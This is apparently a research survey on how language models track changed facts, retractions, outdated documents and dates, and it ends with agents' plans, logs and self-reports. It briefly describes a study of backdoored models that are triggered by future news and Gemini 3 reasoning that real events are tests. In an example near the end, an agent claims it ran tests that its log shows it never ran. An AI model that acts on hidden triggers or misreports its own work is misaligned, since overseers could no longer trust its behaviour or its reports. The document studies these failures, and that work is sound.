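Frontier models are much better at this than the models in the boxes experiments, but their limits fit a similar pattern. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of tracking problems with up to 64,000 changes, and reports results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

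| Kind of change | Example | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A value that never changes | x is 4 | Strong |
| A new value replaces the old one | x is now 2 | Strong |
| The new value depends on the old one | Add 5 to x | At chance in long texts |
| Two values change places | Swap x and y | At chance in long texts |

The drop to chance came at an input length somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. We would expect the contrast if models search the text when asked. To find the current value of x after a series of replacements, a model needs only the last one. If the text adds to x five hundred times, no single sentence contains the answer. StateBench tests only the answers, though, so it can't confirm that this is why the models fail.

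Step-by-step updating may be easier for recurrent networks, which carry a summary forward as they read. The same researchers trained small recurrent networks and transformers on problems with up to 256 changes and tested them on problems with up to 64,000. The recurrent networks remained accurate on every kind of change except swaps. The transformers failed either as soon as the problems became longer than those in training or at about ten times that length.

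Most ordinary documents state new values directly, as in "the database is now on the new server", so the strongest current models should have little trouble tracking these changes. They are more likely to err by treating a change that never took place as real.

### Supposing that someone removed the jar

The boxes task treats every command, such as "Remove the jar from Box 1", as carried out. Its texts contain no merely planned, hypothetical or cancelled removals, so Tang and colleagues' results don't show whether the removal tag depends on the removal actually happening.

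If the tag responds mainly to the words *remove* and *jar*, then "suppose we removed the jar" could set it too, and the model would leave out the jar when asked what is really in the box. The closest existing evidence is that models often left out the hat after an instruction to remove it from a box where it had never been. But that instruction was a command, and a model might handle an explicit supposition better.

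Word order could also matter. In "suppose we removed the jar", the model has already processed *suppose* when it reaches *jar*, so it could account for the supposition before setting a tag. In "removing the jar was only a suggestion", the model reaches *jar* before *suggestion*. Any tag set at *jar* would stay in place, and later parts of the network would have to learn to disregard it. The same problem arises when a text reports a removal and later retracts the report.

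No one seems to have published a test of this. A minimal experiment would start with a jar and a book in Box 1, so that something is left to name if the jar is gone, and then add one of these sentences:

| Sentence | Is the jar still in Box 1? |
|---|---|
| Someone removed the jar from Box 1. | No |
| Someone looked at the jar in Box 1. | Yes |
| Suppose someone removed the jar from Box 1. | Yes |
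| Someone planned to remove the jar from Box 1. | Nothing suggests otherwise |
| Removing the jar from Box 1 was only a suggestion. | Nothing suggests otherwise |

The model would then complete "In reality, Box 1 contains the". After the supposition, it would separately complete "In that case, Box 1 would contain the", where it should not name the jar. The sentence about looking at the jar shows how likely the model is to name the jar when the text mentions it but doesn't describe anyone removing it. An experimenter would also need to vary the objects and their order. Tang and colleagues trained the probe for the tag on commands, so the experimenter would need to check that it also works on past-tense reports.

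If the model leaves out the jar in both completions, and deleting the tag brings the jar back in both, then the tag would be the same for real and supposed removals. If the model answers both correctly, and deleting the tag changes only the answer about the supposed case, then the supposition sets the tag but some later component limits its effect. That component might resemble the routers that select between a character's belief and reality. If the tag appears after a real removal but not after a supposed one, then the model would be distinguishing the two before it sets the tag.

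Code Llama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B would be the natural models to start with, because researchers have already found the tag in the first and measured its effects in both. Researchers could also test Claude's and GPT-6's answers on the same sentences, but a single hypothetical removal would probably be too easy for them. A log with dozens of removals, some proposed and some carried out, would be a better test.

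## When a statement or plan is withdrawn

*Retraction* means withdrawing an earlier statement without asserting its opposite. Suppose a log says that the team moved the database to a new server on Friday, and on Monday the author adds, "Ignore my Friday entry, I mixed up two projects." The database could now be on either server. If the author had instead written "the team did not move the database", a reader would know that it was still on the old server. A retraction often comes after the reader has already drawn conclusions from the statement.

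### Contraction, revision and reasons

Logicians distinguish *contraction*, which is giving up a belief, from *revision*, which is accepting a new belief and dropping whatever conflicts with it. "Ignore my Friday entry" calls for contraction, and "the team did not move the database" calls for revision. The terms come from a theory that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985.

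Contraction may also require removing other beliefs that depend on the withdrawn one. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that records the reasons for each of its beliefs. Suppose such a program holds the belief that the logs are on the new server for two reasons: the team moved the database and the logs go with it, and a monitoring page lists log files there. If someone withdraws the report of the move, the program keeps the belief because the second reason remains. If someone withdraws the monitoring page as well, the program drops the belief, but it doesn't add a belief that the logs are somewhere else.

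When a statement is withdrawn, its words stay in the language model's input, as does any answer the model has already given. The model also keeps the activations it computed from those words before the retraction arrived. To handle the retraction correctly, it has to stop using the withdrawn statement, keep using the sentences around it, and work out the answer again from what is left.

### Dropping too much

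Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this with a selection task. The rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. The user says that candidate B has priority, so the first answer is B. The user then withdraws that statement and asks again.

| Version | A's score | B's score | C's score | Right answer at first | Right answer after the withdrawal |
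|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer should stay | 7 | 9 | 5 | B | B |
| Answer should change | 9 | 7 | 5 | B | A |

In the first version, B loses one reason for being chosen but has another, the highest score. The ten models were all open, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and nearly always got the first question right. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. Wrongly changing the answer in this case is *over-retraction*, which means giving up a conclusion when one reason for it is withdrawn, even though another reason still supports it.

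The average hides very large differences between models. In the second column of figures below, the models wrote a short explanation before answering.

| Model | Should stay | Should stay, with written reasoning | Should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.2% | 60.6% | 98.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4% | 9.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.1% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3% | 93.4% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97.8% | 98.3% | 100% |
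| Average of all ten | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% |

The high scores in the last column are weak evidence of good reasoning. A model that simply excluded B and chose the better of the other two would be right whenever the answer should change and wrong whenever it should stay. OLMo 3's results fit this pattern almost exactly. Some of the written explanations show the same mistake. In one example, the candidate who lost priority had 837 points, but Gemma 3 27B chose another candidate as having "the highest score at 774". It had the right rule but left the 837-point candidate, the correct answer, out of the comparison. Code Llama's removal tag caused a similar error by hiding an object from every box, though nobody has looked for such a tag in this task.

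On two collections of logic problems, the ten models were also right only 31% and 29% of the time when the withdrawal should not have changed the answer. This is partly because the problems were hard for them, as they had solved only 63% and 53% before anything was withdrawn. Some errors came from confusing contraction with revision. In one problem, the user withdrew both the fact that a bald eagle was blue and the rule that would have implied it, so the right answer was "unknown". Qwen3 32B answered "false" after writing that the statement no longer followed from anything.

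The models did not always over-retract, however. In simple stories about where people had gone, they did slightly worse when the answer should change (56%) than when it should stay the same (65%).

Extra instructions helped only a little. In five of the models, an instruction to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the priority task by 8.6 points in cases where the answer should not change. General advice to read carefully and be accurate raised it by 7.0 points, so most of the gain didn't depend on explaining what a withdrawal means.

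Fine-tuning worked much better. After Park and colleagues trained the same five models on the priority task, each was right at least 98.8% of the time when the answer should not have changed. The training carried over poorly to the other tasks, raising the same measure by only 2 to 6 points on average. The models may therefore have learned how the priority task works rather than a general habit of checking what still supports a conclusion.

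### Keeping what should go

The opposite error is to continue as if nothing had been withdrawn. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind the double consistency test) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes the memo for the board. The user then explains that it is an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why something failed. The assistant acknowledges this and adds some causes of the failure, but the memo still reads like a pitch to the board. Here the assistant has to withdraw its own guess, since the user never mentioned a board.

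Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which Google has since replaced, were tested on writing, planning and coding tasks in which an ambiguous request came either before or after its clarification. Success was 7 to 10 points lower when the ambiguous request came first. In that order, the models succeeded on 69% of writing tasks but only 24% of coding tasks. The coding answers also scored about twice as high as the writing answers for traces of the abandoned interpretation. An early guess about a program can affect its data structures and every function that uses them, whereas a writer can often fix a wrong tone sentence by sentence.

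The models sometimes acknowledged a correction without acting on it. In coding tasks, they acknowledged the correction 94% of the time and revised their work 86% of the time. In a small follow-up test, Lin and colleagues told the models to discard their earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. The success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the traces of the old interpretation disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the answers, including its own, so these figures need checking with other judges.

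### A proposal that never took effect

A change that a user proposes and then rejects is closer to a cancelled plan. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested this with 414 tasks in mathematics, coding, database queries and tool use. In one, a user buying four bags asks about buying two instead, then decides to stay with four. The correct total is still $300, but a model that treats the rejected proposal as accepted will answer $150.

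Eight models averaged 55.4% accuracy when the user spread the task over several messages, and 47.4% when the user also proposed a change and then rejected it. Two harmless clarifying questions alone lowered accuracy to 51.0%, so the proposal accounts for roughly 3.6 points beyond the effect of a longer conversation. Many of the new errors contained the rejected content.

The models also differed greatly. When the whole exchange was in a single message, adding a rejected proposal cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on database queries from 79% to 44%, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell only from 94% to 93%. In the same comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 95% to 84%. So some recent models can almost ignore a rejected proposal in a short text, but not on every kind of task.

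### Facts that make an old memory out of date

A later statement can sometimes make an earlier one out of date without withdrawing it. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't refer to cycling, but an assistant planning the user's commute should take the injury into account. They wrote 400 cases of this kind and hid each case's two relevant conversations among many others, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

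In half of the cases, the old and new messages concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as with the leg and the commute. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 55.2% overall, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. The table gives Gemini's results for three kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example | Same fact | Knock-on effect |
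|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly whether the old fact still holds | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | The user cycles daily, so how should they maintain the bike? | 30% | 14% |
| Mentions neither fact | How should the user get to work this week? | 71% | 55% |

The model could usually tell that a memory was out of date when asked about it, but it seldom objected when a question assumed that the memory was still correct. The drop from 92% to 30% is too large for a few debatable cases to explain, but some of the scoring seems strict. For example, a person with a broken leg may still want to look after their bike, so a helpful assistant might simply answer the question.

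Chao and colleagues also examined attention in two Qwen 3.5 models. The models drew clearly on both the old and the new conversation when they processed the question, but drew much less on the old conversation when they processed the new one. This fits the evidence from the boxes task that models mostly combine information only when a question requires it, though attention patterns alone can't prove that.

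An experimental memory system instead compared new information with old memories as soon as it arrived, and marked any memories that were outdated. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through gains on the first two kinds of question. On questions that mentioned neither fact, GPT-4o-mini with the system scored only 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro without it.

### An outdated list of rules

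Developers often add a list of current rules to every request to help the model follow them. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested what happens when such a list is out of date. In one conversation, the user asks the model to end every answer with END and later changes this to DONE. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each handled five conversations in which the user had revoked or changed a rule.

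| What the model received | Answers that followed the old rule |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 1 of 35 (2.9%) |
| The conversation and an outdated list | 26 of 35 (74.3%) |
| The conversation and an updated list | 0 of 35 (0%) |

The models rarely had trouble with the change itself. They made errors when the list presented the old rule as still in force, and many of them may have treated the list as the higher authority. The updated list did no harm, but there was only one error for it to prevent, so the test can't show that it is better than having no list.

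Even an accurate list of rules can make a model's answers match withdrawn rules more often if it names them. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B lists that were always accurate. Its answers matched a withdrawn rule 13.0% of the time with no list, 14.8% with a list of current rules only, and 38.0% with a list that also named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading. An answer can match some of these rules by chance, which accounts for part of the 13.0%. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) points out that a model that only mentions a withdrawn rule, perhaps to explain that it no longer applies, has not resumed following it.

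A model can keep an accurate list of which rules have been withdrawn and still follow the withdrawn ones. Varshney and Yadav trained the same Llama model to list the current and withdrawn rules before each answer. For the kinds of rule it had trained on, the list was exactly right 92% of the time, yet its answers matched withdrawn rules 26% of the time, up from 11% before training. The training had rewarded the model for following rules but had not penalised it for following withdrawn ones. The researchers then trained it on pairs of its own answers, marking the one that followed a withdrawn rule as worse, and the rate fell to 4%.

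### Which error to expect

Much of this evidence fits the explanation that models rely heavily on what the text closest to the question suggests about an item, and too little on which statements depend on which others. In the priority task, the last message before the question withdraws something about B, and many models drop B altogether. In the cycling example, the question assumes that the user still cycles, and most models answer as if this were true. An outdated list likewise presents an old rule as current at the point where the model must answer.

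The "do not follow" list doesn't fit as well, since the old rules are clearly marked as no longer applying. Naming a rule may be enough to make a small model more likely to follow it, even under that heading. The amount of work already based on the withdrawn item also seems to matter. The priority task requires only one letter, which is easy to change, whereas a half-written program gives a model a lot of old material to continue from.

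This explanation is only a hypothesis, because no single experiment has varied all these factors in the same models. The clearest evidence of over-retraction comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest Qwen model rarely made the error on the priority task. The opposite error appears in larger commercial models too, though researchers tested those models on longer and harder tasks.

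### A cancelled plan with half the work done

Both errors can occur with the same cancelled plan. Suppose the team planned to move the database on Friday. It booked downtime, told the users, copied half the files and installed a security update on the new server, which another project also needed. On Thursday the manager cancelled the move. A reader can check what each belief or decision depends on, as a truth maintenance system does.

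| Belief or decision | What it rests on | After the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| The database will be on the new server by Saturday. | The plan | Give it up |
| Half the files are on the new server. | The copying | Keep it |
| The users expect downtime on Friday. | The message to them | Keep it until someone writes to them again |
| The team should keep the downtime booking. | The plan | Reconsider it |
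| The new server should keep its security update. | The plan and the other project | Keep it |

The cancellation changes the team's plans but not the work it has already done. A model that retracts too much might report that the new server has no files, or recommend removing the update, while one that retracts too little might remind users to prepare for Friday's downtime. The results on knock-on effects suggest that models will have more trouble with the downtime booking than with the database's location, because the cancellation notice may not mention the booking.

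The remedies can also conflict. Telling a model to discard all its assumptions about the move might stop it from sending the reminder, but could also make it discard the fact that files were copied. A list of current facts should therefore include the files and the users' expectations, and someone has to update it when the cancellation arrives. The cancelled plan could go in a separate history, so the team can still find out why the new server has files on it. *PACMI* (2026) describes a similar agent memory, which tracks how memories depend on one another and keeps outdated ones as historical records.

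None of these experiments used a cancelled plan with finished preparations, but Park and colleagues' paired design would work for one. After describing the cancellation, researchers would ask the model where the working database is and whether the new server has any files. The model could get the first question wrong if it ignored the cancellation, and would get the second wrong if it treated the whole plan as if it had never existed.

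## Documents written at different times

A plan and its cancellation are often in separate documents, and a language model receives whichever ones a search tool finds. It has to work out which document describes the present situation. Dates are the obvious clue, but a document can have several, and the answer may depend on which one the model uses.

### Four orders

Suppose a team's files contain three documents:

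- a notice from 3 March, announcing that the team will move the database to the new server on 20 March
- a message from 15 March, in which the manager cancels the move
- a help page published on 2 April, which repeats the old notice word for word

On 5 April, someone asks a model where the database is. Four orders could affect the answer.

| Order | In the example |
|---|---|
| Event time: when things happened or were due to happen | The cancellation (15 March), then the planned move (20 March) |
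| Publication time: when each document appeared | Notice, cancellation, help page |
| Position in the input | Whatever order the search tool returns |
| Order in training | Unknown, and the model may never have met these documents |

The database is probably still on the old server, because the manager cancelled the move and nothing written later shows that it was back on. The help page is the newest document, but its text was written before the cancellation. It also announces a move for a date that had already passed when the page appeared, which suggests that somebody copied the text without checking it. If the date had been 20 April, the page could have been announcing a new plan.

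A model that relies on the most recently written document will follow the help page and may conclude that the move took place. Relying on the last document in the input works only when the cancellation happens to come last, as it does in two of the six possible orders. Sorting by event time puts the planned move after the cancellation, which makes it look as if the team revived the plan. A majority vote also fails, because two documents announce the move and only one cancels it.

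To answer correctly, a model has to recognise that the message cancels the plan in the notice and that the help page copies the notice. Dates can help it find these connections, but they aren't enough on their own.

The answer also depends on the date the question is about. On 10 March it was correct to say that the team planned a move, but not that the team had moved anything. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) uses a similar rule to train models to reason as of a past date. A critic model may accept a statement that an event was scheduled if people could have known this by the cutoff date, but it must reject any statement that an event after the cutoff had already happened.

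### Old text next to new text

Many AI systems use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some of those passages are out of date. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, then generated questions that each had a current answer and an outdated one. The prompt included the current date, the date each passage was last changed, and an instruction to prefer the most current information.

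A correct answer scored 1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1. The table shows average scores, multiplied by 100. Every input included a passage with the current answer and two on a similar subject that didn't contain the answer.

| Model | No outdated passage | One outdated passage, newest text first | One outdated passage, newest text last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 78.6 | 54.4 |
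| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 44.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.1 | 4.9 | 48.3 |

A single outdated passage lowered every score, even though the current answer was also present. The best order for the passages depended on the model. Llama 3.1 70B did better with the newest text first, while Qwen did far better with it last.

Ranking newer pages higher reduced the share of questions with an outdated document in the search engine's top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current document from 87% to 70%. The outdated passages came from earlier versions of the same articles, which makes them unusually hard to tell from the current ones.

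Larger and newer models can also accept outdated text. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. On software questions, the rate was lower, at 17% to 35% for the models tested. A model is often right to follow a document over its own memory, since the document can be newer than its training, but it is a mistake to assume that this is always the case.

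A value that changes many times is even harder to track. *Learning to Forget* (2026) summarises an experiment by Wang and Sun (2025) in which models read a series of values, each replacing the one before, and then had to give the latest. Accuracy fell towards zero in proportion to the logarithm of the number of old values, even though the latest value came immediately before the question. Telling the models to ignore the old values helped only slightly.

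*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models and found that, in all of them, old values disrupted the recall of new ones more than the reverse. More than 97% of the wrong answers came with no sign of doubt. Qiao and colleagues (2026) also found that repeated updates can bias models towards earlier values.

It is less clear which old value a model tends to give. Under a different procedure, *When Context Changes* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be recent old values rather than the first one. It also found that when a model answered with an old value, the current one could still be recovered from inside the model.

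These are stress tests, and the frontier models tested on StateBench handled simple replacements well. But *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar problem in two Qwen models with a simulated agent memory. Retrieving more text lowered their accuracy even when that text included the latest statement, so retrieving an update doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

### Collection dates

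A *collection date* is the day a program fetched a copy of a document. If a program fetches an old page today, the copy gets today's collection date even though its text is old. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this date affects a model's answers when it shouldn't.

One study gave models two versions of the same Wikipedia page, each with its revision date, and asked them about a particular day. For example, models had to say which ice hockey team Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025.

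| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Revision date | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Collection date, first run | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection date, second run | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

The right answer is the Boston Bruins in both runs, because only the collection dates differ. But across 595 pages, five open models were 38 to 51 percentage points less accurate when the older version had the collection date that matched the question. Accuracy fell from 77% to 28% for Qwen 2.5 72B. When models stopped giving the right answer, they mostly gave the outdated one instead. The other four models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi-4, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 3.5 35B with reasoning switched off.

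On a smaller set of 128 pages, the models still lost 38 to 51 points when told not to choose by collection date. With invented companies and projects, which they couldn't know from training, they lost more than 90 points.

These models seem more likely to choose a copy whose collection date is close to the date in the question, regardless of how the prompt defines the collection date. They weren't just choosing the earliest copy, because the effect remained when both collection dates were on or before the date in question and the matching copy was the later one. Swapping two collection dates that were months away from that date made little difference.

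Reasoning reduced the problem in some models. When Oh and colleagues let Qwen 3.5 35B reason before answering, its loss shrank from 30 points to 11, but Nemotron 3 Nano lost 52 points despite reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost no more than about 2 points on the Wikipedia pages. On the invented records, both were perfect at high effort, but Claude lost 14 points at low effort, mostly because it added text to correct answers and the strict scoring marked them wrong.

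The strongest models therefore had little trouble with this test. The researchers also chose the dates to provoke errors, so the results don't show how often collection dates mislead working systems. Still, anyone using an open model should check whether its input includes such dates and needs them.

A program can avoid part of the problem by giving the model only the newest version that existed on the date in question. This raised accuracy on questions about the earlier date by 15 to 31 points compared with showing both versions without collection dates. But the program has to be able to match versions of the same page. In the database example, it would have to identify the help page as a copy of the 3 March notice.

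### Searching by time

Search programs can also use dates to choose documents. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *event time* from *insertion time*. For a document, event time is the period it is about, and insertion time is when someone added it to the collection. For a question, event time is any date it mentions, and insertion time is when the user asked it.

The distinction is useful when rules change. Suppose a university introduces new graduation rules but lets students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old ones. Answering a question about a student who enrolled in 2020 then requires the old rules, even years later. The newest document is the wrong one to use here, although nobody has made a mistake or copied anything.

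If a rule is valid from date s to date e, and the question is about date q, TimelyRAG measures their distance in time as

distance = 0 if q is between s and e; otherwise the smaller of |q − s| and |q − e|

The method adds smaller terms that compare insertion times with each other and with event times, then combines the total with an ordinary measure of how well the document matches the question's subject. If a document has no clear event time, the method uses its insertion time instead. When it relies on insertion times, it also excludes documents added after the user asked the question.

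This improved a standard measure of search quality by up to 28.6%. Nam and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to write the test questions and built a synthetic set of documents to go with them, which is probably more orderly than real files.

The method wouldn't solve the database example by itself. All three documents are about a move on 20 March, so their event times don't distinguish them, and comparing insertion times favours the help page. Someone could mark the notice as valid only until 15 March, but would first have to recognise that the manager's message cancelled it.

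Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar (2026) point out in *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* that the passage with the latest stored date gives the current fact only if the stored dates are the dates of the facts. In one of their collections, the stored date is the first date a program found in the passage, or 1 January 1970 if it found none. A passage about somebody's latest job could therefore be dated to the year they were born.

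Searches can also specify an order of events. An aid worker might want reports of a storm followed by flooding and then evacuation, but not reports in which the evacuation came before the storm. Eirew, Avisar and colleagues (*Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?*, 2026) tested search methods on 50 such queries and about 6,000 disaster reports. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how high it ranked the relevant reports.

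| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words and ignores their order | 0.35 |
| Best of the neural retrieval models | 0.29 |
| Best standard reranking model, which re-sorts the results of BM25 | 0.45 |
| Matching events to sentences in any order | 0.36 |
| Matching events to sentences in the right order | 0.50 |

The neural models, which convert texts into lists of numbers meant to capture their meaning, did worse than word matching. Explicit instructions to consider the order of events did not consistently improve the results. The last two methods in the table use the same scores for individual sentences, so the difference between their results shows how much enforcing the order helps. All the search models were small. A large language model might do better if it read each report in full, but this would take much more computation.

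Eirew and colleagues studied the order of events within a report, not the dates of separate reports. Their result still matters for cancelled plans, because a search tool that ignores order may treat "planned, then cancelled" and "cancelled, then planned again" as the same story.

### What a model retains about training order

A model's training data may also include the notice, the cancellation and the help page. Retaining some information about which came later would help the model.

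Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found that models retain information about training order. They gave 16,000 famous people meaningless aliases so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. They then split the aliases into six groups and trained Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another, using questions and answers about facts such as when each person was born.

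The researchers then asked a new kind of question about each alias, such as what it stood for, and recorded the model's activations. They averaged the activations for each group and projected the six averages onto a difference vector between the first group and the last. The averages lined up in exactly the order of training. A probe could tell aliases in the first group from aliases in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases it hadn't trained on. It did worse at telling apart groups next to each other in training.

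The model could also learn to report this information. In a version with two training stages, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it further to identify which stage an alias came from, and it was right about 80% of the time on new aliases, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that a model can use the signal after being trained to do so, but not that it uses the signal when it answers ordinary questions.

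Further training changes the signal, so it isn't a fixed record of when the model first saw each group. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier group again, that group moved to the "most recent" end. Training on a group for longer also moved it that way. After 30 more rounds of training on all six groups mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still better than chance even though the model had now seen every group equally recently.

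The signal was much weaker for individual facts. When every alias appeared in both stages but with different questions, probes identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time. Further mixed training removed even this weak signal. The main effect also appeared in Qwen 2.5 models and in Llama 3.1 8B, but the researchers tested no larger models and trained none from scratch.

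The order in which a model trains on documents also need not match the order of the events they describe. A model can train on text about last year's election before text about ancient Rome. If the help page came after the cancellation in training, its repetition of the old notice might make the cancelled plan look more recent. This is only a guess, because the experiment tracked names, not competing claims about the same database.

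### Past, future and the current year

A model could instead use what it has learned about the world to judge whether an event is in the past. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) found that probes on model activations could separate past events from events after the model's training with about 90% accuracy. They worried that someone could train a model to behave normally until it was given news from after its training, and they built models that did this.

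High accuracy here doesn't show that a model has a clear representation of the current year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this by asking models for the current year and by checking whether the next word after openings such as "In 1960 there" was more likely to be *was* or *will*. They took the model's implied current year to be the year at which present and future forms become more likely than the past tense.

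In 13 models without assistant training, the implied year was within about 10 months of the end of the training data on average. In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers found a single direction in the activations for the year that controlled the verb's tense. Copying the activation along that direction from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another usually changed the tense to match the year in the first prompt.

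But telling a model the year often changed only one of the two measures. The researchers did this by adding "The current year is…" to the instructions, followed by one of 351 years.

| Model | Gave the new year when asked | Changed verb tense at the new year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53% |

Other ways of updating the year also failed to correct both the verb tense and the stated year. Editing the weights of OLMo 2 1B could change either one, but left the other unchanged. A model can therefore repeat the date in its instructions while its choice of words still reflects the end of its training. Most of the target years were decades from the present, which makes the test harder than an ordinary update of a year or two. Verb tense is also only one habit, so a model that gets it wrong may still reason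 correctly about dates.

### When real events look like forecasts or fiction

A model's training data ends at a fixed date, its *training cutoff*. Any text in that data about later years must be a plan, a forecast or fiction, because nobody could yet report what happened. A model that judges new text by its resemblance to that data may therefore mistake a true report of a later event for one of these. Retrieving more articles won't necessarily help, because the model may treat each one as another part of the same fiction.

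Models can also be wrong about when their own training ended. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists April 2024 as Claude Sonnet 4's self-reported cutoff, but its developer, Anthropic, gives January 2025.

Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that in November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. Its training data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet connection. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model accused Karpathy of trickery until it could look up current information, and then apologised.

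Even with internet access, models didn't always distinguish actual events from hypothetical ones. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes the reasoning Gemini 3.0 Pro produced while answering questions about current events using web search.

| Question | How the model's reasoning classed the real news |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | Satire or an alternate reality |
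| Which language models are at the frontier? | Fictional projections |
| Did the vice president host a show from the White House? | A counterfactual scenario, used to test the model |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | A forecast that the user wanted presented as news |

The model gave each of these real events a different wrong status. Its instructions stated the correct date, but in its reasoning it treated the date as further evidence that it was being tested. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar gap between the year a model can repeat and the year its language implies, but they didn't test Gemini 3, and the cause may be different.

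According to the post, the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the model could report the news correctly while reasoning as if it were hypothetical. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes similar reasoning when the model edited a nonfiction newsletter about AI, which it decided to treat as "a purely fictional scenario". The same suspicion could do more harm if an agent mistook a real computer system for a simulated one.

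Other chatbots have denied real news in their final answers. In January 2026, a few hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. It used their free, default versions, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* adds that ChatGPT blamed the supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, also got the news wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

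Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* reports that *Wired* called such errors expected behaviour, because a model's knowledge ends at its training cutoff. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT had no record of the capture, but it doesn't justify denying that it happened. A model with no information about the past few hours should leave the event's status undetermined, or search for news before it answers.

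## What an agent planned, what it did and what it believes it did

An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands, such as reading a file, running a program or moving a robot. The software adds the result of each command to the model's input, and the model processes that whole input before choosing the next command. Its plans, commands, results and comments are therefore all in the same text. "Run the tests" may appear there as an intention, as a command or as part of a report on finished work, and the model has to distinguish these uses.

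Suppose a user asks an agent to connect an application to a new database server. There are then four things to distinguish.

| | Where it comes from | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The agent, before it acts | Read the settings, change the server address, run the tests |
| Execution log | The surrounding software, during the work | The agent read two files and edited both. It ran no tests. |
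| Self-report | The agent, afterwards | "I changed the address and ran the tests, which pass." |
| State of the environment | The computers themselves | Both files have the new address, but the application can't connect. |

The agent doesn't write the execution log, so it can't add a test run that never took place. But even an accurate log may not show the state of the environment. Here both edits succeeded, but something else, perhaps a firewall, keeps the application from connecting.

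### From the plan to the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans, logs and self-reports from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code. They assigned every planned step, command and claim to one of six types, which turns each record into a short sequence. In the example, the sequences are:

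- plan: read, write, execute
- log: read, read, write, write
- report: write, execute

Let LCS(A, B) be the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both A and B in the same order, with or without other steps in between. *Divergence* measures how far the log departs from the plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / number of planned steps = 1 − 2/3 = 0.33

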